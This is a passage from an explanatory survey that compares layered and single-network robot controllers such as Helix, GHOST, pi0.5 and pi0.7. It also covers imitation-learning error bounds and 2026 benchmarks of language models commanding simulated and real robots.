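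S2 in the original Helix is a VLM with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. S1 has 80 million. Figure trained the two together on about 500 hours of recorded movements by robots that people controlled remotely. For each clip of these movements, another VLM generated an instruction that might have led to it. During training, an algorithm measured how much S1's movements differed from the recorded ones. It then adjusted S1 to reduce the difference and, working back through the vector, adjusted S2 as well. No engineer defined what the numbers in the vector stand for.

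While the robot runs, S2's vector is always slightly out of date because S2 takes longer to compute than S1. Figure therefore trained S1 on vectors computed from earlier images, with a gap that matched the real delay.

S0 is much smaller, with ten million parameters, and Figure trained it separately. It learned in simulation to follow more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, adapted to the robot's joints. Training ran more than 200,000 simulated robots in parallel under varied physical conditions, so that S0 would also work on real robots. S0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

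In Figure's main demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes. It performed 61 actions without human help and closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. This shows that the design can do the task, but Figure does not report how many attempts failed, so its success rate is unclear.

### Words, positions or a learned vector

The signal between a slow layer and a fast one can take several forms. NaVILA uses words, which a person can read. But "pick up the mug" does not specify where to hold it, so the fast layer has to determine that.

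Target positions are more exact. *GHOST* (Krishna, Eisner and colleagues, 2026) trains an upper network to predict where four points on the robot's gripper should be at the end of the current phase of a task, such as the moment it closes on a cup. The system marks these points on the camera images as heatmaps, and a lower network, which never receives the verbal instruction, moves the arm towards them. Because a human hand also has fingertips and a palm, the upper network can learn from videos of people as well as from robots.

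| Signal | What it conveys well | What the lower layer must work out | Who sets its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | The object and the action | Exact positions, force and timing | Ordinary language |
| Target positions | Where the hand should go | Force, speed and the path | The designer |
| Learned vector | Whatever reduced errors in training | Depends on the training | The training |

Krishna and colleagues also replaced the positions with a learned vector that encoded a predicted hand path, keeping the design of the upper network the same. The robot folded a baby's onesie in 83% of 30 trials with positions (margin of error 13 percentage points), compared with 47% with the vector (17 points). This shows that an interface simple enough to draw on a picture need not reduce performance, but not that positions would improve Helix, whose vector comes from training both networks together.

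Helix's vector is partly a non-specific command. According to Figure, S2 does not plan footsteps or specify how the arms and legs should work together. It also updates too slowly to direct individual corrections. But the vector can be very specific about the task, since it has to convey which object to pick up and where to put it. A vector of 500 numbers, each with only eight distinguishable values, could carry 1,500 bits, far more than is needed to choose among McCulloch's modes and enough to describe a whole posture in detail. S1 has its own cameras and could work with less information, but the training that Figure describes does not require S2's commands to be vague.

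If nobody can read the vector, nobody can check the robot's goal before it moves, as people could with TCA's tree of goals. Engineers also cannot write a rule that blocks a dangerous goal at this point in the controller, because they cannot tell which vectors represent it. They could still limit the joint targets that S1 sends to S0, since those are ordinary positions, but they could not tell from a joint target whether the robot is reaching for a cup or a knife.

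Faults are also harder to locate in Helix than in GHOST. When GHOST did poorly at folding towels, Krishna and colleagues retrained only the upper network, using robot demonstrations instead of videos of people. Success rose from 40% to 90% with the same lower network, which had never trained on towels, so the fault lay mainly in the predicted positions. If a robot running Helix picks up the wrong cup, S2 may have sent the wrong vector, or S1 may have responded wrongly to the right one.

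Figure argues that separating S1 and S2 lets its engineers improve each one independently. They can change each system's internal design separately, but the same numbers might mean something different coming from a newly trained S2, and S1 would then need retraining too. A designer could also have S2 describe its goal in words, but the description would have the same weakness as RoboDawn's written plan.

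### Boundaries in the wrong places

Critics of layers object that designers have to decide where one job ends and another begins before they know what the robot will face. Figure itself makes a version of this objection. Many humanoid robots have one controller for walking and another for handling objects, so they walk, stop, steady themselves, reach, grasp and walk again. Figure calls the handovers between them slow and brittle, because lifting an object changes the robot's balance and each step changes what it can reach. Figure's Helix 02 avoids this split between arms and legs because S1 and S0 each control the whole body.

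Boundaries between slow and fast work can be wrong too. Krishna and colleagues mark the end of a phase wherever the gripper opens or closes, which suits picking up a plate. They concede that this may not work for pouring or stirring, where the gripper stays closed throughout. Someone pouring a drink has to watch the level, adjust the tilt and decide when to stop, all in one continuous movement. If a slow layer decides when to stop, the cup may overflow before the order arrives, but a fast layer would need the owner's preferred fill level to make that decision.

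One reply is to design the layers together. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) treats the planner, the controller that follows its plans, and the interval between plans as a single design problem. The design specifies what each layer assumes about the others and what it guarantees them. A planner might assume that the arm stays within two centimetres of the planned path. If the controller can guarantee only five, the designer finds the mismatch before running the robot. The method needs a mathematical description of the robot and its limits, which is easier to provide for an arm than for a full kitchen.

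The layers need not run at very different speeds. *A Robust Control Architecture for Multirate Systems and their Interconnections* (Berberich, 2026) gives conditions under which a system stays stable when its controllers run on several clocks, even if the clocks are irregular or run at similar rates. A designer can use these conditions to work out, for example, how much faster one controller must run if another slows down. However, they apply only to linear systems, in which doubling every input doubles the response, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of clocks. *Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) covers a safety filter that uses a simple model of a more complicated robot, but leaves layers of very different kinds to future work. A VLM above a balance controller is a clear example.

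Training can partly compensate for a badly placed boundary between layers. In Helix, it adjusted both S2 and S1 and changed what the vector between them conveys. But Figure's engineers still chose to have two networks and gave the slow one, S2, no direct control of the joints. Without that boundary, one network would have to understand the instruction and also react as fast as the quickest part of the job requires.

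## The case for one learned policy

In every controller described so far, an engineer decided where one part ends and the next begins. Supporters of a single learned policy would leave this decision to training. One network turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and its training examples determine how it divides the work internally.

A boundary in the wrong place can also cut off information that a later part needs. If a separate vision program reports the position of each drawer but not the shape of its handle, the arm will fail on an unusual handle, however good the arm's own program is. In a single network, training traces each error in the movement back through all the stages, so the image-processing stages can learn to pass on whatever the movement depends on.

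*World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) adds that errors spread through the interfaces between modules. It also acknowledges that modules let engineers inspect what passes between them and replace one without rebuilding the rest. Engineers lose much of this ability with a single network.

### From a vision-language model to a policy

Engineers usually start a VLA from a VLM that has already trained on images and text from the web, so it can connect the word "mug" with pictures of mugs. They then collect demonstrations, mostly by having people control robots remotely, and record the camera images, the joint positions and the commands at each moment. Further training adjusts the network until it outputs similar commands itself. The usual goal of this training, called the imitation objective, is to make the following average as large as possible:

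E[log π(a | o, ℓ)]

Here o is what the robot's sensors measure, ℓ is the instruction, and a is the short run of movements that the person commanded next. π(a | o, ℓ) is the probability that the policy gives to that run, and E is the average over all the demonstrations. If the policy gives the person's movement a probability of 0.9, the logarithm is −0.11. At 0.5 it is −0.69, and at 0.01 it is −4.6, so training corrects the policy most strongly where it gives the person's choice a very low probability. The formula scores how well the policy matches the demonstrator and doesn't measure whether the plate reaches the sink.

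The main example is π0.5, which the American company Physical Intelligence released in April 2025. It outputs one second of movement at a time, divided into 50 steps. Black, Brown and colleagues report in *π0.5* that each step contains 18 or 19 numbers, which set target positions for the arms, grippers and torso and a speed for the wheeled base. Simple controllers then drive the motors towards these targets, without separate path planning or collision detection.

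### Turning noise into a movement

Demonstrators often do the same thing in different ways. If half of them move the robot's hand around the left side of a vase and half around the right, a network that learns the average will hit the vase. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, describe how newer policies avoid this by learning the whole range of demonstrated movements and generating one of them. π0.5 does so with a method called flow matching, which works as follows:

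1. During training, an algorithm mixes a demonstrated movement with random noise. The mixture is τ × movement + (1 − τ) × noise, where τ is between 0 (all noise) and 1 (all movement).
2. The network receives the mixture, τ, the images and the instruction, and estimates the difference between the movement and the noise. Training reduces the error in that estimate.
3. When the robot runs, the network starts from fresh noise. It estimates the difference, adds a tenth of it, and repeats this ten times.

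For a single joint with a demonstrated target of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, the difference is 1.2, and the mixture at τ = 0.25 is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the network estimates the difference perfectly, ten additions of 0.12 raise the joint's value from −0.4 to 0.8. In the vase example, some random starting points lead to the left-hand route and others to the right-hand one, and very few end in the middle.

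π0.5 does this for at least 900 numbers at once, using a smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, that draws on the VLM's internal activity. In the first phase of training, the VLM learns to output movements as tokens, the same kind of units in which it outputs text. Black and colleagues report that tokens make training faster but are slow to produce one after another, so they add the action expert in the second phase.

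### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

π0.5 trained on about 400 hours of data that Physical Intelligence collected from mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources. These sources included stationary arms in other homes, laboratory robots doing jobs such as grinding coffee beans, and captioned images and questions from the web. People also labelled the steps of longer tasks, and expert users guided a robot through housework by choosing one verbal command after another.

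Black and colleagues tested the trained policy in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket. They attempted each task ten times, and many of the tasks took two to five minutes. Black and colleagues report consistent success, but they gave partial credit for unfinished work, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink would score about 50%.

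A separate experiment varied the number of places in the mobile-robot data from 3 to 104, while keeping the amount of training data the same. Performance in mock homes generally rose with the number of places. With 104, the policy did about as well as one that had also trained on data from the test homes. The policy therefore gained little from data on the homes where it worked, for tasks it had practised in many other places.

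Physical Intelligence's post on its *π0.5* model (2025) reports tests in which the company left out parts of the training data and had the robot move one named object out of several.

| Training data | Success with familiar kinds of object | Success with unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| No web data | 82% | 74% |
| No laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| No stationary robots in homes | 57% | 31% |

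The two columns come from different sets of tasks, so the 94% does not mean that unfamiliar objects were easier. Within each column, data from other robots made a large difference, even though those robots had different bodies. Web data mattered mainly for unfamiliar objects.

π0.5 still made frequent mistakes, both in choosing steps and in carrying them out. Unfamiliar drawer handles gave it trouble, its own arm sometimes hid the spill it was wiping, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. Its robots also stood on wheels, so the tests do not show whether a similar network could keep a walking robot upright.

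### A commander and an executor in one network

If s is the subtask that π0.5 names before it moves, such as "pick up the plate", Black and colleagues write the policy as a product of two parts:

π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, ℓ)

In π0.5, the same network chooses a subtask from the images and the owner's request, then chooses movements from the images and the subtask. It chooses subtasks less often than movements. One network can therefore contain a commander and an executor that run at different speeds, though in π0.5 an engineer designed that division.

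The words have more influence than the written plan in RoboDawn, because the movement stage receives the subtask as an input. But it does not receive the original request, so if the owner asks for all the cups except the blue one and the network names the subtask "pick up the cup", it has no information about the exception.

### What π0.7 added

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a policy with about five billion parameters that trains on clumsy and failed attempts as well as good ones (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*). Each training example has labels for how long the attempt took, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment. When the robot works, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a fairly fast run.

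Ai and colleagues tested the effect of the labels on laundry folding. They trained one set of models with labels on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the demonstrations, and another set on the same data without labels. Performance kept improving as they added worse data with labels, but without labels the added data could make the policy worse, because the training didn't distinguish good demonstrations from bad ones.

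π0.7 can also receive subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later. A picture can show how the gripper should hold a refrigerator handle, which "open the fridge door" leaves out. A separate world model with 14 billion parameters generates these images, and a separate planner can choose the subtasks. π0.7 can run without either, but with both it is a system of three networks and less of a single policy than π0.5 was.

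In one test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its laundry data came from other robots. It succeeded in 80% of trials. Ten experienced operators, who controlled the same arms remotely and had never folded shirts with them, succeeded in 80.6%. Matching these operators is a much lower standard than matching a person who folds shirts by hand.

The robot failed when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, because the task was new and had too many stages. But it could do the task when a person talked it through with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then trained the planner on those instructions, without collecting new movement data for the task, and the robot did about as well without the person. Like STRIPS, the planner extended the robot's abilities by putting known actions in a new order.

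Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data and range from 60% to 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They acknowledge that they cannot be sure which tasks are new, because the training data is so large that a related skill may appear in it under another label. The results also come from the company's own tests.

### Predicting images together with movements

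A VLM learns from still pictures and text, which contain little information about how things move. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) argues that this is why VLAs handle new objects better than new movements. A VLA can move a can to a picture of a celebrity who never appeared in its robot data, because it has already learned to move cans, but it fails to untie a shoelace if no demonstration included that skill.

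Their alternative, a world-action model, predicts the coming camera images together with the movements. Their model, NVIDIA's DreamZero, starts from a network that has already learned to generate video from web footage. In principle, its task has two parts:

π(future images, a | o, ℓ) = π(future images | o, ℓ) × π(a | o, future images)

The first part predicts how the scene will look as the task proceeds. The second works out which movements would produce those images, a problem known as inverse dynamics. For the shoelace, the first part can learn from videos of people untying laces. Any robot data can help train the second, whatever the task, because it only has to link changes in the picture to movements of the robot's arms. DreamZero trains both parts as one network.

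In NVIDIA's tests on real robots, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the best VLAs on new tasks and in new environments. Training it on 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or another robot, with no record of the movements, improved its results on unseen tasks by more than 42% in relative terms. *Zero-WAM* (2026) similarly trains a policy to follow a video of a person doing the new task.

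Lu and colleagues point out that a convincing video can still be useless to a robot. If the predicted hand passes through a cupboard door, a real arm cannot follow it. Ye and colleagues found that DreamZero's movements closely match its predicted images, so a bad prediction is likely to produce a bad movement. Generating video is also slow. Ye and colleagues made DreamZero 38 times faster to reach about seven sequences of movements a second, roughly the rate of the slow network in the original Helix.

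### How small errors grow

Demonstrations only show what to do in situations the demonstrator reached. If the robot's hand drifts three centimetres to one side of a cup, and no demonstrator ever made that error, the policy has no example of how to correct it. Its next movement may be worse, taking the robot still further from anything in the training data.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the classical result, which Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. If a policy errs with probability ε at each step in the demonstrator's situations, the expected number of mistakes over H steps is at most about

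min(H, εH²)

The square arises because the first mistake could happen at any of the H steps and could spoil up to H steps. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the chance of making any mistake is about 0.1, so the policy would make up to 0.1 × 100 = 10 mistakes on average. A policy that recovered immediately from each mistake would average 0.1 mistakes.

| Steps | Time at 50 steps a second | Mistakes with immediate recovery | Classical bound |
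|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 seconds | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 2 seconds | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | 1 | 1,000 |

The bound overestimates the number of wrong steps. Even if every step after the first mistake went wrong, the expected number over 100 steps would be 4.9, because a late mistake leaves fewer steps to go wrong. The bound also describes the worst case. For a five-minute task of 15,000 steps, it allows every step to be wrong, yet π0.5 completed tasks of that length. Many slips in housework leave the robot in a situation it can handle, since the next image still shows the cup.

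Making fewer decisions can reduce the problem, because there are fewer points at which one error can lead to another. A robot that carries out all 50 steps of each run before looking again makes only two decisions in 100 steps, but it moves for a second at a time without correcting itself. π0.7 compromises by carrying out only 15 or 25 of the 50 steps before it switches to a new run.

Corrective data addresses the cause more directly. In the standard method, DAgger, the policy controls the robot and an expert gives the right action for each situation the policy reaches. These answers are added to the training data, and the policy is trained again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this as reducing the mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets.

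According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), DAgger replaces H² in the bound with μH if mistakes are recoverable. Here μ is an upper limit on the loss from one wrong action when an expert takes over afterwards. If μ is 5, the bound for 100 steps falls from 10 mistakes to 0.5. This assumption fits a dropped sponge well but not a dropped glass. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without such an assumption, asking the expert cannot improve the worst case.

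Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, also trains the robot on situations that its own actions produce. Physical Intelligence had used it to train specialist policies for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. π0.7 learned from recordings of the specialists' practice, from earlier models' test runs and from moments when a person stepped in to correct a robot. It matched the specialists' success on these tasks, but did significantly worse when Ai and colleagues removed the runs that robots had carried out on their own from its training data. This suggests that recovery examples help, although the removed data also contained some of the best performances.

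Researchers disagree about how much the length of a task contributes to the problem. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that the choice of loss, the measure of error that training reduces, also matters, and that most experiments favouring DAgger did not test its effect separately. DreamZero replaces predicted images with real ones after each run of movement. This stops errors in the video from accumulating, but it does not undo the robot's physical mistakes, such as knocking over a cup.

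### Whether training on movements erodes reasoning

A VLA gets its general knowledge from the VLM it was built on, and training on movements changes the parameters that store this knowledge. This could explain the loss of reasoning ability that Guo and colleagues warn about. A policy may also learn to ignore instructions if the demonstrations make them unnecessary. If every robot in the data takes food from the refrigerator to the microwave, the policy can predict the movement from the images alone.

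Physical Intelligence's first remedy was to keep web data in both phases of π0.5's training. This made no significant difference to the full cleaning tasks in mock homes, but it helped the robot choose subtasks and recognise unfamiliar objects. π0.7 followed requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" far better than earlier models. When Ai and colleagues asked it to move food from the microwave to the refrigerator, which went against the pattern in its data, it needed subgoal images to succeed. Those images came from a separate world model with its own training on web images, so that model supplied much of the required knowledge.

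Physical Intelligence's second remedy in π0.7 is to stop errors in the action expert's movements from changing the VLM. The protection is only partial because the VLM still learns to predict movements as tokens, which Ai and colleagues consider a more stable form of training. Blocking the action expert's errors also limits the main advantage claimed for a single network, that every error can adjust every stage. Figure did not block them in Helix, where errors in the fast network could adjust the slow one.

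## Experiments that compare ways of dividing control

Helix and π0.7 differ in data, robot bodies and tasks as well as in design. Some experiments instead keep the robot and tasks the same and change how the parts of the controller work together.

### A planner above a policy

At Google DeepMind, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, ran such an experiment on a two-armed tabletop robot, mostly in simulation. A VLM acted as the planner and a VLA as the executor, in this loop:

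1. The planner receives camera images, sometimes with a written description of the scene and a record of its recent commands.
2. It sends the executor one short command in words.
3. The executor turns that command and the current images into movements until a stopping rule returns control to the planner.
4. The planner looks at the new scene and sends the next command.

In one task, the owner asks the robot to put all the long things in the bowl. The planner has to identify these as the banana and the pen, then instruct the executor to put them in the bowl one at a time. In what Hu and colleagues call a flat VLA, there is no planner, and the executor has to act on the original request directly.

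The experiments compare the flat VLA with two hierarchies that use the same executor. In the simple hierarchy, the planner answers without reasoning first, receives only images, has no memory and takes over at fixed intervals. The best hierarchy combines the options that did best in separate tests. Each simulated result is an average over five tasks, with 200 attempts at each task and two minutes per attempt.

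| Arrangement | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks with indirect instructions | Fruits placed by the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat VLA | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Simple hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

The simple planner made no difference on short tasks, which resembled the executor's training examples. On long tasks, such as putting three cubes into a cup, adding the simple planner raised the score by 15 points, and improving the planner and its links to the executor raised it by another 26. These figures have a statistical error of one to two points. When the real robot had to put fruits on plates of the same colour, the setups ranked in the same order, but 15 fruits in five trials are too few to measure the gap precisely.

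### What made the hierarchy work

Hu and colleagues also changed one component at a time. These are some of the results on long tasks.

| Component | Options and success rates |
|---|---|
| Planner, with reasoning | Small 58.2%, medium 52.4%, large 53.1% |
| Executor | Small 41.3%, large 52.4% |
| Small executor after extra training in the simulator | 7.5% |
| When the planner takes over | After a time it predicts 43.5%, every 8 seconds 52.4%, when a detector reports success 57.4% |
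| What the planner receives | Images 38.8%, images and a description based on object positions 47.9%, images and a description based on contact data 52.4% |
| Lessons from ten earlier attempts | Without 52.4%, with 60.0% |

The size of the planner made little difference. Hu and colleagues suggest that a small VLM already has the knowledge these tasks require, and that a large one might be more useful for tasks such as operating an unfamiliar coffee machine. Reasoning before each command made more difference, raising the small planner's success rate from 48.7% to 58.2%.

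The executor had to understand whatever the planner wrote. When Hu and colleagues gave the small executor extra training in the simulator they used for the tests, the hierarchy almost stopped completing long tasks. They think the executor became worse at following commands that were worded slightly differently. They saw a similar effect when they repeated parts of the study with another family of planners, π0.5 as the executor and a different set of simulated tasks. Training π0.5 on a single instruction cut the hierarchy's success rate from 73.3% to 32.0%. RCS avoided this problem by letting each module accept only the commands in its library, but a planner that writes free sentences needs an executor that can follow many different wordings.

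The timing of the handover also affected the results. The planner was poor at predicting how long a command would take, because the executor's speed varied. A success detector could be wrong 10% of the time without doing any harm. At higher error rates, false reports of success did the most damage, because the planner then moved on before the robot had finished a step. Returning control to the planner more often generally improved success but required more computing, and Hu and colleagues recommend intervals of four to eight seconds. A two-minute attempt has room for up to 15 commands at eight-second intervals but only three at 40-second intervals, so the shorter interval lets the robot recover from several bad commands.

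### How far the result supports separate layers

The best simulated hierarchy used information that a real robot would not have. The simulator gave the planner data on which objects were touching, and gave the success detector the true state of the scene. In tests of single components, however, the contact data raised success on long tasks by less than five points compared with object positions that a VLM estimated from images. The real robot used only camera data and still did much better with a planner than without one.

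A more serious limit is that nothing in the scenes moved by itself, and Hu and colleagues assumed that delay did not matter. These conditions remove the main disadvantage of a slow planner, so the study cannot show how the hierarchy would perform with a dog moving around the kitchen. It also does not test the argument from balance, which depends entirely on delay.

The hierarchy also included a second model with its own general knowledge and computing time, whereas the flat VLA had trained mainly on short clips of movement. These extra resources may explain some of the gain, and a single network with the same resources might have gained as much. Hu and colleagues count π0.5 as hierarchical, although it is one network. Their results are good evidence that a planning stage helps on long tasks, but they don't show whether that stage needs its own network.

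Hu and colleagues accept that a perfect VLA would not need a planner, but they expect executors to become reliable at short commands first. To imitate such an executor, they wrote a script that used the simulator's data to carry out short commands almost perfectly. With the full hierarchy above it, the robot succeeded in about 95% of attempts at some difficult long tasks. Weaker versions of the hierarchy did much worse, with success rates near zero in some cases. The script did nothing unless it recognised the verb and nouns in a command, so clumsy wording hurt performance more than it would with a learned executor.

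There is also evidence that dividing control in the wrong place hurts performance. In many systems, a VLM writes a plan in words and a separate model works out where each action should happen. Microsoft's *GroundedPlanBench* reports that models that learned to choose actions and locations together did better than these divided systems on a benchmark and in real-world tests. The result counts against separating what to do from where to do it, and GHOST passes positions to its lower network for the same reason. The result is still compatible with putting a fast controller beneath the model that chooses actions and locations.

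### Language models in direct command

In late 2026, several groups tested general-purpose language models that control a robot without a VLA below them. Interest grew after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Astra can specify the exact positions the gripper should move through, which earlier general models mostly left to a lower-level robot model. It pauses for seconds at a time to work out the next movement. Controlling the robot this way is the same kind of central command that RoboDawn uses.

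Nvidia compared two ways of using Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks. Astra had no additional training on robot data. The results appear in unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026).

| Controller | Success rate | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Astra in a continuous coding session | 74.8% | About $36.40 per successful task |
| Astra as a direct policy | 66.3% | About $1.96 per successful task and 18.6 seconds per response |
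| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a dedicated robot policy | 36.8% | Milliseconds per response |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | Milliseconds per response |

The coding session raised Astra's success rate by 8.5 percentage points but multiplied the cost by almost 19. With or without the session, Astra succeeded far more often than the dedicated policies that Nvidia ran. This result favours central command for a task in which nothing moves until the robot touches it. However, an 18-second pause would rule Astra out as the only controller for anything that can fall, spill or move away.

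How well models control a robot by writing programs also depends on the functions available to them. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes CaP-Agent0, a coding agent that had to work from low-level functions. It matched or beat programs written by people on four of seven tasks, and performed about as well as π0.5 on a benchmark with moved objects and reworded instructions.

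### A humanoid that can walk but not load a dishwasher

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes AA-Robotics-Sim, a larger test than the preview run with physical robot arms a month earlier. Nine language models each controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*).

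Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could save notes and code. It then made ten scored attempts in scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each time with only those saved files. Attempts that partly succeeded earned partial credit.

GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, came first with 71.0 points out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5. Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. In every attempt at the walking task, all nine models got the robot to its goal without disturbing any packages. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

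The main difficulty was grasping. Laurente-Ticong reports that whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot carried it pressed between its palms, without closing its fingers around it. The models did well at walking, where a fast specialised controller did part of the work, and badly at using the fingers, where the feel of an object matters from moment to moment. Supporters of layered control would predict this pattern, but it is not a clean test of their view, because picking up a wet plate may simply be harder than crossing a room.

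Anthropic came closer to separating the two explanations by testing language models on humanoid and four-legged robots through several interfaces. Some interfaces required the model to control the body directly, and others let it steer a policy that had already learned to move. Anthropic concluded that the models could not control humanoids without such a policy. On a good run, though, a model could write or download its own tools and slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze. The highest-scoring model, Mythos Preview, is older than the leaders in AA-Robotics-Sim, so newer models may need less help.

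### One movement at a time or several

A commander can also send too few commands at a time. A group named Robocurve had Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright, first with its original control software and then with a modified version. The modified version let Astra adjust the speed of movements and send several commands without a new model response after each one. The model was the same in both tests, and each version was allowed the same number of calls to it. Laurente-Ticong gives the results.

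| Measure | Original software | Modified software |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of the model per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

If the two versions were equally reliable, a difference in success this large would arise by chance in about 3% of such experiments. The savings in time and cost are too large to doubt, but Robocurve changed both the speed of movement and the number of commands, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

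The result seems to conflict with the DeepMind study, in which returning control to the planner more often improved success. The results probably differ because the teams counted different things. Hu and colleagues treated the planner's delay as unimportant, so the robot lost very little by taking an extra look at the scene. Robocurve's robot had a limited number of calls, and each extra look used one. When every response counts against a limit, a designer would do better to send longer sequences when little can go wrong and shorter ones when the gripper is about to touch something.

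Longer command sequences also shift some control to the software beneath the model, which has to detect a slip or a collision while the arm carries out the commands. Robocurve's experiment did not rely much on that software because the bottles stood still until the arm reached them.

### Removing feedback and history

RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark with 78 tasks, offers some evidence about what information a commander needs. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four language models controlled robots through the same software. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra nearly tied overall, at 76.28% and 75.99%. The language models outperformed dedicated policies at following instructions and spatial understanding, but a dedicated policy named Paimon beat all four at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring.

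The testers then removed parts of the system one at a time. When the model no longer received a measurement of how far each movement had departed from its command, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. The average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Without depth measurements, success also fell to 80%, although attempts took less time on average.

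These results support the argument that a central planner can cope with an uncertain world if it keeps comparing its commands with what happened. They also show that this comparison is slow when a large model makes it. A tabletop task took half an hour, and a fast local controller that corrected missed grasps by itself could save much of that time.

In the test of action history, the robot had to put a block into a box. The complete system succeeded in all four layouts. Without a record of the model's previous actions, it succeeded in two, and in the other two it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. Four layouts is a very small sample, and Hu and colleagues found that the length of the planner's record made little difference. Both findings could be right, because the shortest record in that comparison still included the previous step, which may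 be enough for a planner to avoid repeating a mistake.

The models also lacked some practical knowledge about handling objects. In one attempt, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. After the prompt told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The article promotes the benchmark as well as reporting on it, so its claim of an 89.5% correlation between simulated and real results needs independent confirmation.

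### The same work with and without a body

Robots' Last Exam, which launched on 28 November 2026, comes closer to isolating the difficulty of controlling a body. It sets models simulated jobs in places such as cafés, shops and laboratories, and a job counts only if the model completes every step. Nine models attempted 16 jobs in two forms, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc*. In the easier form, the model controls free-floating grippers and can move the camera anywhere. In the harder form, it controls a simulated Astribot S1, whose arms have a limited reach and can get in each other's way.

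| Model | Jobs completed with floating grippers | Jobs completed with a full robot body |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

None of the other six models completed a job with the full body either. Fable could plan and carry out five jobs when it did not have to control arms, so its failures on those jobs with the full body probably came more from movement, or from losing the freely moving camera, than from misunderstanding the jobs. A lower layer that worked out reachable arm movements might prevent some of these failures. RoboDawn already uses separate software for this.

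Most of the jobs were too hard for every model, even without a body, and small errors at each step can explain much of that. Fable succeeded in 46 of 80 single tasks (57.5%) that started from a prepared scene. If a job consisted of five such tasks and each succeeded or failed independently, Fable would complete about 6% of jobs.

Another benchmark, LADDER, shows the same decline over long sequences. Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* reports that the best language models succeed about a third of the time on tasks of eight to ten actions. For a nine-action task, that corresponds to about 89% success per action. A leading dedicated policy could move a single object but almost never completed five or more actions in a row. In both LADDER and the DeepMind study, controllers with a capable planner did better on long sequences.

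### Rankings against dedicated policies

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one index. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark, so the odds for a lead of d points are

10^(d/400)

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2,051, compared with about 1,250 for π0, the dedicated policy that led the index in October 2024. The difference of about 800 points corresponds to odds of about 100 to 1 in Astra's favor. Language models held first and second place in the index, ahead of every dedicated policy.

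A language model can have high odds of beating π0 and still leave most tasks unfinished. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, the best language model fully completed one attempt in ten. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing. GPT-6.2 Astra also rates 382 points higher than its coding skill would predict, which Playground takes as a sign that the companies behind the leading models have begun training them specifically for robots. If so, the model's lead is partly evidence for learning from robot data, and weaker evidence of what a general model can do as a commander.

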